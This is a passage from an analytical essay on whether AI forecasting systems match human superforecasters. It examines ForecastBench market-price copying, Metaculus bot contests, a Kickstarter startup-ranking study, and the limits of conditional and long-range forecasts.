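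As evidence that humans still lead, Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0, but a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064, which is hardly worse. One correct forecast at 100% also doesn't show whether the forecasters were knowledgeable or overconfident. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but a full list of scores would be better evidence than its chosen examples.

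### How much comes from the market price

In August, *The Copier Line*, by a writer using the name Dominus (2026), examined copying using ForecastBench's public data and code. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price after a correction for the number of tests, and none did significantly better.

Dominus describes this as the price the forecasters had been shown, but the scoring code uses the price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. The same analysis includes a fairer test of copying, in which 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than someone who simply submitted the price shown to forecasters.

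Before the correction, Cassi's program (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were the only two entries that beat the market. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom researchers chose for their earlier record. It is less convincing for Cassi's program, which became famous for ranking near the top of the same leaderboard, because the best of several hundred entries will usually look better than it is.

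The most informative test ran ForecastBench's own basic models on the same market questions with and without the market price. Scores use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant 50% forecast scores 50.

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | about 50 |
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
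| The price they were shown, unchanged | 70.9 |

With only the question and what they had learned in training, the models did barely better than a coin toss. Seeing one current number raised their score by about 17 points. They would have done better still by repeating that number, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average.

For these models and questions, knowledge from before the cutoff was of little use without current information. This fits the narrower version of the objection to learned systems, which concerns the weights rather than the input. But a market price summarises other forecasters' views, most of them presumably human, so the test does not separate the value of recent facts from the value of those forecasters' judgement. The basic models also lacked the search tools that the leading programs use. Metaculus cites an experiment in which removing search from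 one such program multiplied its Brier score by 3.6 on questions whose answers nobody yet knew.

Current information only partly makes up for old training. In another study that Metaculus cites, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions about the news fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Accuracy still fell, though by less, when the models were given relevant articles.

Murphy tested whether more elaborate programs improve on a simple mixture of market prices and base rates (how often similar events have happened before). In a backtest on 400 ForecastBench items from late 2025, the mixture scored 69.9 on the Brier Index. Murphy's own program scored 73.3 and was the only one of four to beat the mixture significantly. Its gain was clear on dataset questions, but its 2.3-point lead on market questions could have been chance.

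Vaticinus Research (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion in an unreviewed preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. It claims that over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, language models have added almost no information to the market price, while superforecasters added much more. But its figure for superforecasters comes from the same single round in 2024. The superforecasters had seen the market prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

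### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs its own contests between professional forecasters and programs, or bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals have strong records on the site. In the spring of 2026, ten of them answered 99 of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of a team of leading bots. It chose that team by its results on other questions, so that bots could not get onto it merely by being lucky on these 99.

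| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The score is logarithmic, so −20 means roughly that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The professionals' lead in 2026 was small enough that it could have been due to chance (p = 0.247). The interval was also less than half as wide as a year earlier, with about the same number of questions, so the two teams' forecasts had probably become much more alike.

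Nine of the ten professionals still had a higher total score than every individual bot. However, forecasters earned nothing for unanswered questions, and some bots missed many. One bot that answered only 71 questions had a higher average score than six of the professionals. The bots also did better as a team than the best bot alone, although adding weaker bots eventually made the team worse.

AI systems did better still in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that they came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. It was the first time an AI system had won. The winning bot's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

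The Cup is weaker evidence about the best human forecasters, because they may not have entered. It also gives the most points to whoever is closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a program that can recheck every question each morning over a person with less time. Frequent rechecking is useful to anyone who buys forecasts, but it is different from better judgement on a given day.

Telling the Future (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author used to think that programs would do worse because they lack the tacit knowledge people get from living in the world, and now thinks this matters less. He thinks people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long. For one question in the Cup, Preseen's program read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election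 board, which few human entrants could have done.

### Thirty start-ups

Felin and Holweg's argument that machines are poor at recognising promising new ventures can also be tested on future events. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) covers 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training cutoffs. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while fundraising was still open, models and people used anonymous summaries of about 500 words to predict which projects would raise the most. The researchers published the predictions before the results were known.

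Each language model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders. The researchers worked out a ranking from each model's 870 comparisons. The main measure was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money in its own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
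| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Worst of the three | 0.04 | about 52% | Under 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

The study's summary gives a range of 0.04 to 0.45 for "human evaluators", but those are the scores of two investors. The 346 managers each made too few comparisons to produce individual rankings, so the researchers pooled their answers into one ranking, which scored 0.19. The introduction gives the best person's accuracy on pairs as roughly 60%, but the results section gives 67%.

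The best model clearly beat the managers. Its lead over the best investor was less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Choosing the best of about 20 models after seeing the results also exaggerates the machines' performance, though several others had correlations above 0.60. In a second set of 26 projects, with no human forecasters, the correlations were somewhat lower but the leading models were mostly the same.

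Investors may care more about finding the few big successes than about ranking every project correctly, and the managers did as well at this as most of the leading models. The five projects that raised the most included most of the managers' favourites by value. However, one project raised about two fifths of the top five's money, so this measure depends heavily on one or two choices.

These results count against a general claim that language models cannot judge new ventures. Csaszar and colleagues concede that the results do not refute Felin and Holweg's claim about truly novel ventures, because the projects came with standard descriptions and ordinary consumers decided the outcomes within weeks. Money raised on Kickstarter is also only a rough guide to whether a business will succeed. The summaries, written by a language model, may have left out details that an experienced investor would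 have noticed on the original page.

### How new the questions were

The projects were new, but people have been raising money for gadgets on Kickstarter since 2009. Most questions in the other contests were also new cases of a familiar kind. In the spring contest on Metaculus, forecasters predicted how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, a figure with a long history. In the summer Cup, they predicted the price of oil and whether an outbreak of hantavirus would reach five people who had not been on a particular ship. The outbreak was unusual, but epidemiologists know something about how hantaviruses spread.

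In ForecastBench, half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Traders consider these questions nearly settled, and forecasters can score well on them by matching the price. The average forecaster does best relative to the market on questions priced close to 50%.

Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to things staying as they are, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions but bad advice just after a structural break. An average score may reveal little about how well a forecaster foresees change. Suppose 100 questions ask whether some existing state of affairs will end, and it does in five cases. A forecaster who says 5% every time has a Brier score of 0.048. One who foresees two of the changes and gives them 60%, but otherwise makes the same forecasts, scores 0.033. The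 whole difference comes from two questions, so a contest of this size is too small to distinguish skill at foreseeing change from luck.

Most results also arrive within months. ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the three-year forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024 cannot be scored until July 2027. The entry from Cassi's program that Dominus examined has 10 May 2026 in its name. If that is when Cassi first submitted it, none of its dataset forecasts for more than 30 days ahead could have been scored when the institute announced parity that July.

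### Conditional and causal questions

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. Scott Alexander discussed this with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, and a later post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes what they still do not know.

A conditional question asks for the chance of one event if another occurs. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the Democrats win an election, and a 12% chance that they win and the stock market then crashes. The chance of a crash if they win is therefore 12/40, or 30%. To answer well, the forecaster has to know both how likely each event is and how the two are connected.

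There is some evidence that models were bad at forecasting combinations of events. In 2024, Karger and colleagues asked them how likely different outcomes were for pairs of events, such as both happening or only one. GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.076 for superforecasters (lower is better). The superforecasters never saw these questions, so the researchers calculated answers for them by multiplying their probabilities for the separate events, as if the events were independent. This should underestimate how well people would do, so the human lead was probably real, though the models tested are now very old.

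Alexander reports that about a year before his post, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to thought current systems were still behind the best superforecasters, but would not guess whether these systems were better or worse than an ordinary clever person. Their assessment of current systems was expert opinion rather than a test result, and they were working on a new test.

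Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead someone choosing a policy. Alexander's example is whether a bad economy would follow a Democratic victory. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the economy has a 50% chance of being bad before the election. If it is bad, the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning and the economy has a 70% chance of being bad the next year. If it is good, those chances are 40% and 20%. The chance of a bad economy the next year is then about 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose, even though the winner has no effect on the economy.

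The chance of a bad economy after a Democratic victory is (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 53%. After a Republican victory it is 33%. An accurate forecaster would give these figures, but a voter would be wrong to conclude from them that electing Democrats harms the economy, because the election result and the later state of the economy have a common cause, as a barometer reading and a storm do.

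A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving separate answers for a good and a bad economy before the election. Ten such yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to answer but not for a program. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The list also has to include the factors that matter, and Richens and Everitt's theorem has the same limit.

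Researchers cannot rerun an election to see what the other party would have done, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Its researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which shows the true effect of that decision. The results will be evidence about a world with fixed rules.

### Predictions years ahead

The claim that people are better than machines at long-range forecasting has hardly been tested. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. The newspaper adds that good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. Alexander cites one study of forecasts over 25 years, but it covers only people.

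Alexander asked a forecasting program from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. After five minutes of research, it answered 7%, based on 50 years of failed vaccine research and the small effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on cold viruses. This is a sensible use of past evidence, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence of the program's accuracy.

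Alexander suggests that the ideal test would remove everything recent from a model's knowledge and have it predict events that are now history. The Zurich models trained on text from before 1913 are an early step in that direction. Testing them would require questions written by someone who didn't know the answers, because a researcher who picks questions today will tend to ask about the changes that turned out to matter.

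Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a claim closer to the original objection. It quotes the chief executive, Warren Hatch, as saying that when data are sparse and conditions are in flux, "machines are backward looking by definition". This may be true, but neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus has published results that separate questions about changed conditions from the rest, so their scores do not test it.

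Forecasts of AI progress are the nearest thing to a test. Alexander reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set in mathematics, before the end of the year, and he counts this among their failures. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened and adjust slightly, which works badly when the rate of change is unusual.

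Some of the experts he spoke to doubt that the method is at fault. Advances in AI tend to arrive together, so a run of bad forecasts may be one large mistake rather than many independent ones. Either way, people and machines made the same kind of error when AI changed faster than its history suggested.
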